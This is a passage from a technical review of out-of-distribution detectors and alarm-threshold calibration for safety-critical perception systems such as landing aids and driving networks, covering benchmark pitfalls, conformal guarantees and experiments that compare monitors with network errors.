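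The remedy is to clip extreme values in the stored vectors only. For each feature, the method measures how far the stored values lie from their mean, sets a limit at a high percentile of those distances, and moves any value beyond the limit back to it. For ImageNet, nearest neighbours missed 30.4% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and clipping reduced that by 5.65 percentage points. SSD, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, improved much less.

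That difference makes sense because Mahalanobis distance compares an input with averages over all the training vectors. A few extreme vectors inflate the covariance matrix a little but are never used as neighbours. Clipping should help KDE in much the same way as it helped nearest neighbours, though nobody seems to have tried it. In a histogram with equal-width bins, one extreme value would instead stretch the range, so that most of the ordinary values share a few wide bins.

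### Kernel density on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance and KDE under one protocol. The detectors monitored the state of a simulated lunar lander rather than images. This state consists of eight numbers that describe the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground.

The detectors were fitted to 30 normal flights and tested on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Every fault began at step 166 of 500. The AUROC compares scores after the fault with scores from the same time steps of a fault-free flight that started identically. Matching the time steps matters because a lander near the ground looks different from one high up, even when nothing is wrong.

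| Measure | Mahalanobis | KDE |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average over nine faults | 0.649 | 0.730 |
| AUROC, sudden shift in all readings | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| AUROC, stuck engine control | 0.889 | 0.919 |
| False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | 74% | 61% |
| Average steps from fault to first alarm | 109 | 163 |

KDE ranked the inputs better than the Gaussian did. The Gaussian probably did worse because the two leg sensors can only be 0 or 1, and because a lander in flight differs from one at rest. Neither detector was good enough to rely on. The highest average, 0.874, came from a neural model that predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action.

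Mahalanobis distance raised its first alarm sooner, but this apparent safety advantage may be partly due to score drift unrelated to the fault. On flights without a fault, Mahalanobis scores tended to rise after step 166, with later steps scoring higher than earlier ones in roughly two-thirds of comparisons, while KDE scores tended to fall. An alarm that would have sounded without the fault still counts as a detection, and one detector in the benchmark was the fastest on a fault where its AUROC was below 0.5.

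The result carries over poorly to perception, because joint density estimation works with eight numbers but not with 512 channels. However, one of the faults, a delayed reading, has a direct counterpart in cameras: a frozen frame. When Mittag and colleagues replaced each reading with one from a few steps earlier, the best of their eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.697. Delayed readings and frozen frames are normal when viewed individually, so a detector that scores one input at a time can't distinguish them from current ones.

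### Why the rankings change

The choice of network affects detection quality because the detectors model the network's features, not the images. Replacing the ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD table with ViT-B/16 raised the plain Mahalanobis score's near-OOD AUROC from 0.554 to 0.790, with the same ID data and test images. Nearest neighbours, which had been ahead, gained only three points and fell behind.

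The choice of layer affects detection quality because early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and fine texture. Handwritten digits differ from photographs in all of these, so early layers help to reject them. Photographs of unknown and known animals share the same kinds of edges and textures, so early-layer features add noise to the score without adding evidence. No single layer is likely to be best for detecting both a failed sensor and an unfamiliar vehicle.

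The result also depends on which datasets researchers put in each group. Nearest neighbours with a ResNet-50 has a near-OOD AUROC of 0.808 on ImageNet in the COMBOOD table and 0.711 in the OpenOOD table above. The higher figure uses the first version of OpenOOD, which counted iNaturalist and a set of web photographs named OpenImage-O as near-OOD. Version 1.5 moved both to the far-OOD group because they were easy to detect, so the same detector scores lower on the harder near-OOD group that remains.

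Averages can reverse a ranking too. The study of extreme features compares SSD with nearest neighbours on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and gives the share of OOD inputs missed:

| OOD images | SSD (Mahalanobis) | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| LSUN scenes | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Places365 scenes | 21.8% | 22.2% |
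| Average | 13.2% | 10.7% |

SSD missed fewer inputs than the other detector on four of the five sets, but it missed more on average because of iSUN alone. Someone who left out iSUN would have recommended SSD.

Even the same detector can have different published scores. For near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, Rajasekaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.586 for the 2018 Mahalanobis method, while the histogram and box studies both report 0.842. All three report 0.906 for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis figures presumably come from different implementations, perhaps with different layers. A new method can therefore look 25 points better than the Mahalanobis method or almost level with it, depending on which published baseline its authors copy.

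### Tuning on known OOD data

Zhang and colleagues point out that the detectors in several early papers were tuned on the test samples. These included the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, which missed far more images of house numbers when it was tuned without such images.

Some of the advantage is chance. Suppose a method has 20 equally good settings, and random variation between test runs has a standard deviation of one AUROC point. If the variation is independent across settings, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the true value on average. Settings usually resemble one another, which reduces this gain, but many published margins are also below 1.9 points.

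The rest of the advantage is real on the benchmark but does not help on the road, because a detector tuned on images of house numbers learns which layers and directions distinguish house numbers. If its weights are flexible, it becomes partly a classifier of the OOD set it has already seen.

OpenOOD now provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the tests. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 photographs from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the rest of Tiny ImageNet serves as a near-OOD test set. For ImageNet, 1,763 images from OpenImage-O are used for tuning. This is a clear improvement, but detectors are still tuned on images with the same style, resolution and compression as one test source, an advantage that a device in service doesn't have.

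Recent studies still have weaknesses in how they choose settings. Rajasekaran and colleagues chose a constant for their covariance matrix after trying a wide range of values, and they plot the results on test sets. Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues chose five neighbours because that number gave the best results. The BBAS study didn't use OpenOOD's tuning images and argues that its settings hardly matter, but in its own tests the choice of layers alone moved far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.835 to 0.900.

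### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The published comparisons mix the effect of the density shape a detector fits with the effect of how it handles features that vary together. A better experiment would separate these effects by testing every practical combination on the same feature vectors.

| Shape of density | Each original feature separately | Each rotated feature separately | All features jointly |
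|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mahalanobis with a diagonal covariance matrix | Full Mahalanobis distance | Same as rotated |
| Histogram | Plain histogram score | MathWorks' histogram version | Impractical |
| Kernel | One kernel density per channel | MathWorks' kernel version | Joint KDE |

The middle column is the most useful because its three detectors all sum separate scores for the rotated features, so they differ only in the shape they fit to each feature's distribution. If they perform similarly, the simplest is sufficient. Comparing the first column with the second would show what correlations contribute, and joint KDE would show whether any dependence remains after the rotation.

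The comparison also has to give every detector the same labels, features and tuning data. Mahalanobis distance normally uses class labels while histograms and KDE don't, so the experiment should run every detector both with and without labels. Each detector should get the same layers and the same number of principal components, and should be run once with the original feature lengths and once with features scaled to unit length. The histogram's bin count and the KDE bandwidth should be chosen on held-out ID images, for instance by maximizing their average log density, and OOD images should be used only in the final test.

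A same-data comparison should include at least one ResNet and two transformers, because the ranking of detectors is known to reverse between these architectures. It should also include a driving or medical network, because a classifier of small photographs is a poor substitute for either. Each network needs several training runs. The OOD inputs should include unknown objects in ordinary scenes, changes of weather or scanner, and images from failed sensors, with a separate result for each group instead of one average. The ID test images must not have been used to fit or tune the detector.

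Using the same images for every detector also makes small differences measurable. Suppose one detector misses 33% of 1,000 OOD images and another misses 30%. If each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the gap would be only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If both scored the same 1,000 images and disagreed on 10% of them, the gap would be 3 times its standard error. In video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of separate drives matters more than the number of frames.

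None of this requires training a new kind of network. OpenOOD's software can load a trained model and run a detector on its test sets in a few lines of code, and every detector in the table can reuse the same features. For image classifiers, most of the work would be adding the missing detectors, while for driving and medical networks it would be collecting OOD images that nobody has used for tuning.

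## Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold used for FPR95 rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs. At 30 frames a second, that means 5,400 false alarms an hour, too many for a driver or fallback system to handle. A safety team therefore has to set the threshold based on how many false alarms the system can tolerate.

### The false-alarm budget

Suppose the system can tolerate one false alarm in ten hours. Ten hours of video contain 1.08 million frames, so the detector may reject only about one ID frame in a million.

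Confirming such a rate takes even more data. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent frames is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident of meeting the budget, a team therefore needs about 3.2 million independent ID frames with no false alarms.

Thirty hours of video contain 3.2 million frames, but successive frames are nearly identical. If frames must be ten seconds apart to be independent, collecting 3.2 million independent frames takes 9,000 hours of driving. Counting interruptions instead of frames helps, because a road sign that causes 60 rejections in a row interrupts the drive only once. Thirty hours without an interruption would be enough if interruptions occurred independently and at a constant rate. But the rate surely varies with road, weather and light, and a few long drives can't cover all these conditions.

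### The far tail of each detector

The threshold for Mahalanobis distance can be calculated if the features are Gaussian and their mean and covariance are known. The squared distance to the class mean then follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of D squared standard normal values, where D is the number of features. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets its thresholds this way. For 512 features, the average squared distance is 512, 5% of ID inputs exceed 566, and one in a million exceeds 679.

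The thresholds 566 and 679 are so close that small errors in the Gaussian model can greatly increase the false-alarm rate at 679. Suppose that in one ID frame out of every 1,000, the feature vector lies 20% farther from its class mean than the model predicts. Its squared distance is then 44% larger, and about 90% of such frames exceed 679. The detector would raise 97 false alarms an hour instead of one every ten hours. At the 566 threshold, the same frames would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 5.1%, so a test at that threshold would not reveal the problem. Features with the heavy tails that Müller and Hein found could cause many more false alarms.

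The formula is also inaccurate when there are too few training images. With 5,000 images and 512 features, the average squared distance of new ID inputs is about 570, so a threshold of 566 would reject roughly half of them.

Control engineers face the same difficulty when monitoring sensors. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that thresholds based on an incomplete distribution can cause far more false alarms than intended, and looks for thresholds that hold for every distribution with the same known moments. If only the mean and covariance are known, a threshold of D/α, where D is the number of features, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any distribution. With 512 features, the threshold is 10,240 for a 5% rate and 512 million for a one-in-a-million rate, which is so high that the detector would almost never raise an alarm. *Generalized chi-squared detector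 for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) takes a less extreme approach and calculates the false-alarm rate for noise that follows a mixture of Gaussians.

The chi-squared test is more plausible with a few well-understood errors than with hundreds of features. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) borrow such a test from satellite navigation in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network predicts where known points of a runway appear in the image and how uncertain each prediction is. The system estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from these points, projects the points back into the image, and adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by its predicted variance. Four runway corners have eight coordinates, and estimating position and orientation uses six, so the test has two degrees of freedom. They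 found that a Gaussian fitted their network's errors well, but a calibration plot is weak evidence about errors that occur once in a million frames.

A histogram built from 50,000 images cannot be used to estimate how common a one-in-a-million value is, because even a bin with a single image holds one in 50,000. The combined score can reach lower probabilities only by multiplying the probabilities of individual features. Three values that each occur in one image in 100 have a joint probability of one in a million if the features are independent, so the far tail of the score depends on the independence assumption. MathWorks' version also rejects every input with a value outside a histogram's range. With 50 components, keeping those alarms to one frame in a million would take about 100 million training images.

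With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated density beyond the outermost stored example depends mostly on the bandwidth. One unit past that example, its kernel falls to 14% of its peak at a bandwidth of 0.5 and to 0.03% at 0.25. Neither figure is evidence of how often in-distribution inputs occur there. Changing the bandwidth affects the ranking of inputs much less, so a threshold taken from observed scores can work at either bandwidth if the team recalculates it after every change.

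### Thresholds from held-out scores

For any of the three detectors, a team can score ID frames not used for fitting and set the threshold to reject the permitted share of them. This requires no assumption about how the features are distributed. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) does this for the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and then combines the layers. It improved on the 2018 detector's results by 2.82% without using stand-in OOD examples or the compute-intensive change to each input.

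The threshold is only as precise as the held-out sample. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a general bound for m held-out inputs and a threshold meant to reject a share q. With probability 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is at most

q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.4 percentage points, which is tolerable when the target is 5%. Reducing the term to one in a million would take 1.8 trillion inputs. The bound is this loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once.

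Conformal p-values give a sharper guarantee. Engineers set aside v ID inputs as a calibration set and compute, for each new input x,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (v + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p(x) ≤ α. The chance of an alarm on an ID input is then at most α, whichever score is used, because a new ID input is equally likely to take any of the v + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together. Ties can only lower the chance of an alarm.

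Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and α is 5%. If two of them are at least as high as the new score, p is 3/100 and the detector raises an alarm. If seven are at least as high, p is 8/100 and the detector accepts the input. The lowest possible p is 1/100, so this calibration set cannot support a false-alarm rate below 1%. A limit of one false alarm per 1.08 million frames requires about 1.08 million calibration scores.

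Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. A team has only one set, which may give a false-alarm rate above the target. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the actual rate will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) raises the same objection and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the team's own calibration set.

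In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) turn this into a simple procedure. The false-alarm rate varies with the calibration set drawn, following a known beta distribution, so they lower the cutoff on p until the rate stays within the target with the chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a 5% target and 90% confidence, the cutoff drops to about 4.1%. But their published detection rates don't test this procedure, because they set those thresholds on the test images.

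For the driving budget, the same distribution again gives a requirement of about three million frames. If the detector raises an alarm only when a score exceeds all 1.08 million calibration scores, its true rate has a 37% chance of being over budget. With 3.2 million scores, that chance falls to 5%. Because the threshold is the highest calibration score, one corrupted frame in the calibration set could raise it enough to disable the detector.

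### When calibration frames are not typical

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this requirement, but frames from a moving car usually do not. For the same reason, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) rejects the assumption for its sequential observations.

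Ordinary drift in the inputs is enough to invalidate the threshold's guaranteed false-alarm rate. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on ID data from training time raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended. The spread of individual features had changed, and correcting their means did not help. Recalibrating on recent inputs would follow the drift, but it risks including OOD inputs in the calibration data and treating them as normal.

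Quantile thresholds have the same weakness. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) set its thresholds at the extremes of four image properties, such as brightness, and the monitor wrongly rejected 15% of ordinary test images from new runways. Similarly, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that object detectors' confidence thresholds, when tuned once on data like the training set, do not guarantee any particular miss rate after conditions change.

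A detector can satisfy a valid overall guarantee and still perform badly in some conditions. If a tenth of frames are rainy, a detector that rejects 1% of dry frames and 41% of rainy ones still meets a 5% target overall. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore selects a separate uncertainty threshold for each driving condition in LiDAR car detection. The method tries candidate thresholds in a fixed order from the lowest, and stops when a statistical test no longer supports the limit on wrongly accepted detections. If the lowest candidate fails, that condition gets no threshold, which is sensible for a safety case. The method still needs independent frames for every condition.

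### Thresholds fitted to known OOD inputs

A team with only ID data can choose a threshold that sets the false-alarm rate, but not the miss rate. A team that also has OOD examples could instead choose a threshold that catches most of them. Mittag and colleagues use the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of the faulty steps they supply, and then count the false alarms.

The table uses an invented example to show what can go wrong. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for ID frames, 4 for a hazard the team has examples of, and 2 for a hazard it has never seen.

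| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | False alarms per hour | Known hazard missed | New hazard missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of ID frames | 1.64 | 5,400 | 1% | 36% |
| Catch 95% of the known hazard | 2.36 | 1,000 | 5% | 64% |
| One false alarm in ten hours | 4.77 | 0.1 | 78% | 99.7% |

A threshold fitted to the known hazard detects 95% of frames showing that hazard but only 36% of frames showing the new one. The 95% figure would look good in a safety case, but the most important hazards may be ones that nobody included in the data used to set the threshold.

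*ASAT* (2025) reduces this bias by having people identify OOD inputs during operation and re-estimating the threshold from them, so that the share of missed OOD inputs stays below a limit. That could work in a hospital, where specialists review scans anyway, but in a car the review would come after the drive.

### Alarms based on several frames

The last row of the table shows that a detector judging single frames can meet the budget only by missing most hazards. Combining frames can avoid this problem, because a real hazard usually stays in view. If frames were independent, a detector that rejects 5% of ID frames could wait a sixth of a second for five rejections in a row and raise a false alarm only about once in 30 hours.

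Dependence between frames can eliminate this gain. Suppose the detector still rejects 5% of ID frames, but each wrongly rejected frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The detector then produces 540 runs of false rejections an hour, about 354 of which last at least five frames.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, uses the size of each score as well as the number of rejections. It updates a running total C after every frame:

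C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + log(g(s_t) / f(s_t)))

Here s_t is the score of frame t, f is the density of ID scores and g is the density of OOD scores. For the new hazard in the table, each frame adds 2s_t − 2, which averages −2 on ID frames and +2 on hazard frames. An alarm threshold of 13.9 keeps the average time between false alarms above ten hours. The total reaches that threshold after about eight hazard frames, or a quarter of a second. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about one frame of delay. These figures again assume that frames are independent, and also that the team knows g.

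Another approach combines conformal p-values in a martingale, a running product whose expected next value equals its current value while the inputs are ID. One version multiplies the product by 0.5/√p at each frame, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If the p-values are independent and uniform, a product that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

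Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested martingales on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator, using neural networks to compute the scores. On dependent frames the martingale keeps rising even when nothing is wrong, so one of their two detectors uses only the last 5 to 20 frames. This shorter window gives up the formal guarantee, and they chose the alarm thresholds by search. Each setting they list for either detector gave 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 normal drives and no misses in 92 drives with heavier rain than in training. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames. At 20 frames a second, a car at 95 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres in that time.

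The absence of false alarms in the 108 drives is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drives may have been short. The one normal drive plotted lasted 7 seconds. If that is typical, the 108 drives total about 13 minutes, and a detector that averages 14 false alarms an hour would have a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

Pooling p-values over long periods is also risky because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, can then produce far too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. This would hardly affect a window of ten frames with a calibration set of 2,000.

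*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to tell new inputs from old ones instead of using conformal p-values. Each correct answer multiplies a running score by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 answers. For a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera, the monitor needed 15 answers on average to detect added image noise and 22 to detect a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for a conformal martingale. Neither method raised a false alarm in the trials without a shift. But the theory treats a whole taxi run as a single sample, so the method is better suited to detecting a slowly degrading camera than an object on the runway.

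A fixed alarm rule can also fail because ordinary driving varies in difficulty. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) monitors the errors of a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. On three real driving datasets, the errors switched between a low and a high mode, and the high mode accounted for 6% to 42% of them. A threshold suited to a motorway would cause constant alarms in a city, so the paper's CUSUM method adapts the threshold to the current mode.

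Their later detector, in Guo and Su (2026), *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, compares pairs of successive errors with those seen in normal driving, so it accounts for some of the dependence between frames. It cut the average delay from 26.9 steps to 17.5 at a matched rate of false alarms. When they replaced Gaussian errors with heavy-tailed ones, its delay rose by 18%, compared with 52% for a CUSUM that assumes a single Gaussian. The comparison used a mean time to false alarm of about 2, with no unit stated, so the delay at one false alarm in ten hours is unclear.

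## Whether catching unusual inputs prevents dangerous errors

Researchers disagree about how much an OOD detector helps prevent dangerous errors. A well-chosen threshold limits how often the detector rejects ordinary inputs, but not how often the network gives a wrong answer that a vehicle or a doctor then acts on.

### The sceptics' case

An OOD detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones the network gets wrong. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a given network is correct its model scope, an idea they take from *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need*, a 2023 paper by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues. A network may find the runway in fog although it never trained on fog, and may miss it in a clear image much like its training images. A perfect OOD detector would reject the foggy image and accept the clear one, discarding a correct result and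 letting an error through. According to Dario and colleagues, the 2023 paper showed that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for catching errors.

How rough a proxy it is depends on where the errors come from. Let q be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let e_ID and e_OOD be the network's error rates on ID and OOD inputs. Without a detector, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) · e_ID + q · e_OOD

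A perfect OOD detector removes the errors on OOD inputs, q · e_OOD, but not the errors on in-distribution inputs, (1 − q) · e_ID. In the hypothetical example below, one input in 1,000 is OOD (q = 0.001) and the network gets half of those wrong (e_OOD = 0.5).

| Error rate on ID inputs | ID errors per million inputs | OOD errors per million inputs | Errors a perfect detector removes |
|---|---|---|---|
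| 1% | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 500 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 500 | 98% |

The sceptical argument is strongest when the network often errs on ordinary inputs. If it errs on 1% of them, even a perfect detector makes little difference, and the team would do better to improve the network. But if the network errs on only one ordinary input in 100,000, unusual inputs cause nearly all the errors.

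A benchmark that labels inputs only as in-distribution or out-of-distribution counts rejecting a foggy image as a success, whether or not the network processed it correctly. A new detector can therefore rank higher by rejecting more inputs that the network handles correctly, which makes the system less available without making it safer.

Dario and colleagues point out that when a detector that uses the network's own features raises an alarm, nobody can tell whether the input was unfamiliar or the network misread a familiar one. They would class Mahalanobis distance and similar scores as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, and judge them only by how well they predict the network's errors. The OpenOOD tables do not measure this, so by that standard they are the wrong test for these scores.

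### The reply from testing

Defenders of OOD detection argue that a network that misreads one test image in 1,000 can be expected to have about the same error rate in service only if its inputs there come from the same distribution as the test images. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call this match in distribution a crucial assumption behind any performance guarantee. They treat OOD detection as essential because it checks the assumption during operation. Their report comes from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software.

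On this view, rejecting the foggy image is right even if the network would have found the runway, because nobody had evidence beforehand that it would. The same reasoning rules out flying an aircraft faster than its tested speed, even though it might hold together. The model scope also can't be checked in flight, because deciding whether an image lies inside it requires the correct answer for that image, and a system that had that answer wouldn't need the network. The training images are available, so a detector can compare a new image with them instead.

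Counting errors image by image may also understate the danger of unfamiliar objects. If a network misses an ordinary car in one frame and detects it in the next, tracking software can fill in the missing detection. But the network may misidentify an unfamiliar type of vehicle in every frame until a collision, and tracking cannot correct that.

Cima and colleagues themselves describe a weakness in this reply. A detector reduces an image to a smaller set of numbers. If the distribution of those numbers has changed, the distribution of images must have changed too, but images from a changed distribution can still produce numbers that look normal. Their example is a very dark image that software has brightened to an ordinary average brightness, which may still contain less detail than a properly exposed image. An alarm is therefore stronger evidence that the system has left its tested conditions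 than the absence of an alarm is that it remains within them.

And a reason for caution is not yet a demonstration that caution prevents errors. That takes an experiment which counts them.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues measure a monitor by comparing its decisions with the network's errors on n test images:

- Safety gain is the number of images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects, divided by n.
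- Residual hazard is the number that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, divided by n.
- Availability cost is the number that the network gets right and the monitor rejects, divided by n.

Because all three have the same denominator, safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, and safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images rejected. This makes it easy to calculate the error rate among the images that the system still uses:

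residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

That rate matters because a monitor can always lower the residual hazard by rejecting more images, even at random.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to find the runway during a landing. The training set had 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the main test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Under their strict standard, a detection was correct only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of the total area they covered, and a single missed or false runway made the whole image an error.

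They then added three monitors:

1. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejects any image taken outside a defined landing cone, which extends 3 nautical miles from the runway and allows descent angles between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees.
2. The density monitor measures four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a beta distribution to each property over the training images and rejects an image if any value lies in an extreme tail.
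3. The box monitor groups the network's features for correct training detections into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It rejects a detection whose features fall outside the boxes.

The density monitor closely resembles a histogram score because it models each property separately and ignores unusual combinations. However, it uses the image rather than the network's features.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

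| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images that were errors | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Density | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and density | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
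| Density and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, because the combined reduction is nearly the sum of the separate reductions.

Most of this improvement came from using fewer images. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 0.120. The density monitor alone did almost the same as random rejection, with a residual hazard of 0.161 compared with 0.163. Adding it to the other two monitors led to many more rejections but did not change the error rate among accepted images, so the sceptics are right about this monitor on ordinary images.

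The box monitor did better. Nearly two in five of the predictions it rejected were wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. But it still let through four-fifths of the wrong predictions.

This was a hard setting for OOD detection, because a network that fails on a fifth of its test images is even worse than the one in the first row of the invented example. The test images were also not all ordinary. Dario and colleagues removed images outside the landing cone from the training data, about 36% of what was available, but left such images in the test set. (There is a small inconsistency in the results as well. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and with one runway per image that implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, not 20.2%.)

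### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, they altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor was not involved because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged. The table shows some of the results.

| Corruption | Network error rate | Density: residual hazard | Density: availability cost | Box: residual hazard | Box: availability cost |
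|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Mild defocus | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.082 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

Under mild noise, the density monitor removed every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. Rejecting every image would have prevented just as many errors. Under severe noise, rejecting nearly every image seems sensible, since the network was wrong on four in five.

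The fog result illustrates the disagreement between the two camps. The network was right on 71% of the heavily fogged images, and the density monitor rejected nearly all of them. Judged by errors, this is a very poor result, because most of the images it rejected were ones the network got right. But the system's specification requires clear daylight without fog or rain, so a pilot should not be relying on it in fog. The density monitor enforced a limit of the ODD that the ODD monitor could not check, because the ODD monitor had data only on the aircraft's position and attitude. Dario and colleagues add that a high rejection rate is acceptable because such corruptions are rare.

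Frosted blur is more worrying because it raised the network's error rate from 20% to 39%, yet the density monitor rejected 19% of images both with and without the blur. The blur evidently left the four properties within their usual ranges, which is the failure that Cima and colleagues describe.

The box monitor failed differently, rejecting 46% of the network's right answers and only 6% of its wrong ones under severe noise. This is probably because it checks the features of objects the network has detected. If noise makes the network miss the runway, the monitor has nothing to check and raises no alarm. A Mahalanobis or histogram score computed for each detected object would have the same problem. A score for the whole image avoids it, but may not react to one small object.

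Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too much of the time for safety-critical use. Their experiment doesn't directly test any of the three detectors in this report, so repeating the measurements with Mahalanobis distance would be useful.

### Rejecting pixels in driving scenes

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested Mahalanobis distance against the errors of three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. For each of 19 classes, the researchers fitted a Gaussian to the network's outputs for correctly labelled training pixels. In new images, they discarded any pixel whose distance from the Gaussian of its predicted class was too large.

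They describe the result as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Risk is 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that still get a prediction. Their example of a safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%.

The table shows the IoU of the network that handled unfamiliar data best, a DeepLab model built on a ResNet-101, and each network's coverage at 15% risk. KITTI-360 comes from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-east Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel.

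| Test images | IoU, DeepLab ResNet | Coverage, DeepLab ResNet | Coverage, PSPNet | Coverage, DeepLab MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 81.0% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| KITTI-360, training part | 76.1% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 62.2% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 74.7% | 93.5% | 86.2% | 46.4% |
| A2D2 | 68.8% | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
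| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

On roads near the training cities, the networks met the risk limit while discarding few pixels, except for the MobileNet version on KITTI-360. On roads farther away, they could meet it only by discarding almost the whole image, except for the DeepLab ResNet on A2D2, which kept 42.7% of the pixels and would have kept half at a risk limit of 15.2%. On BDD100K, even the best network would have needed a risk limit of 28.6% to keep half the pixels.

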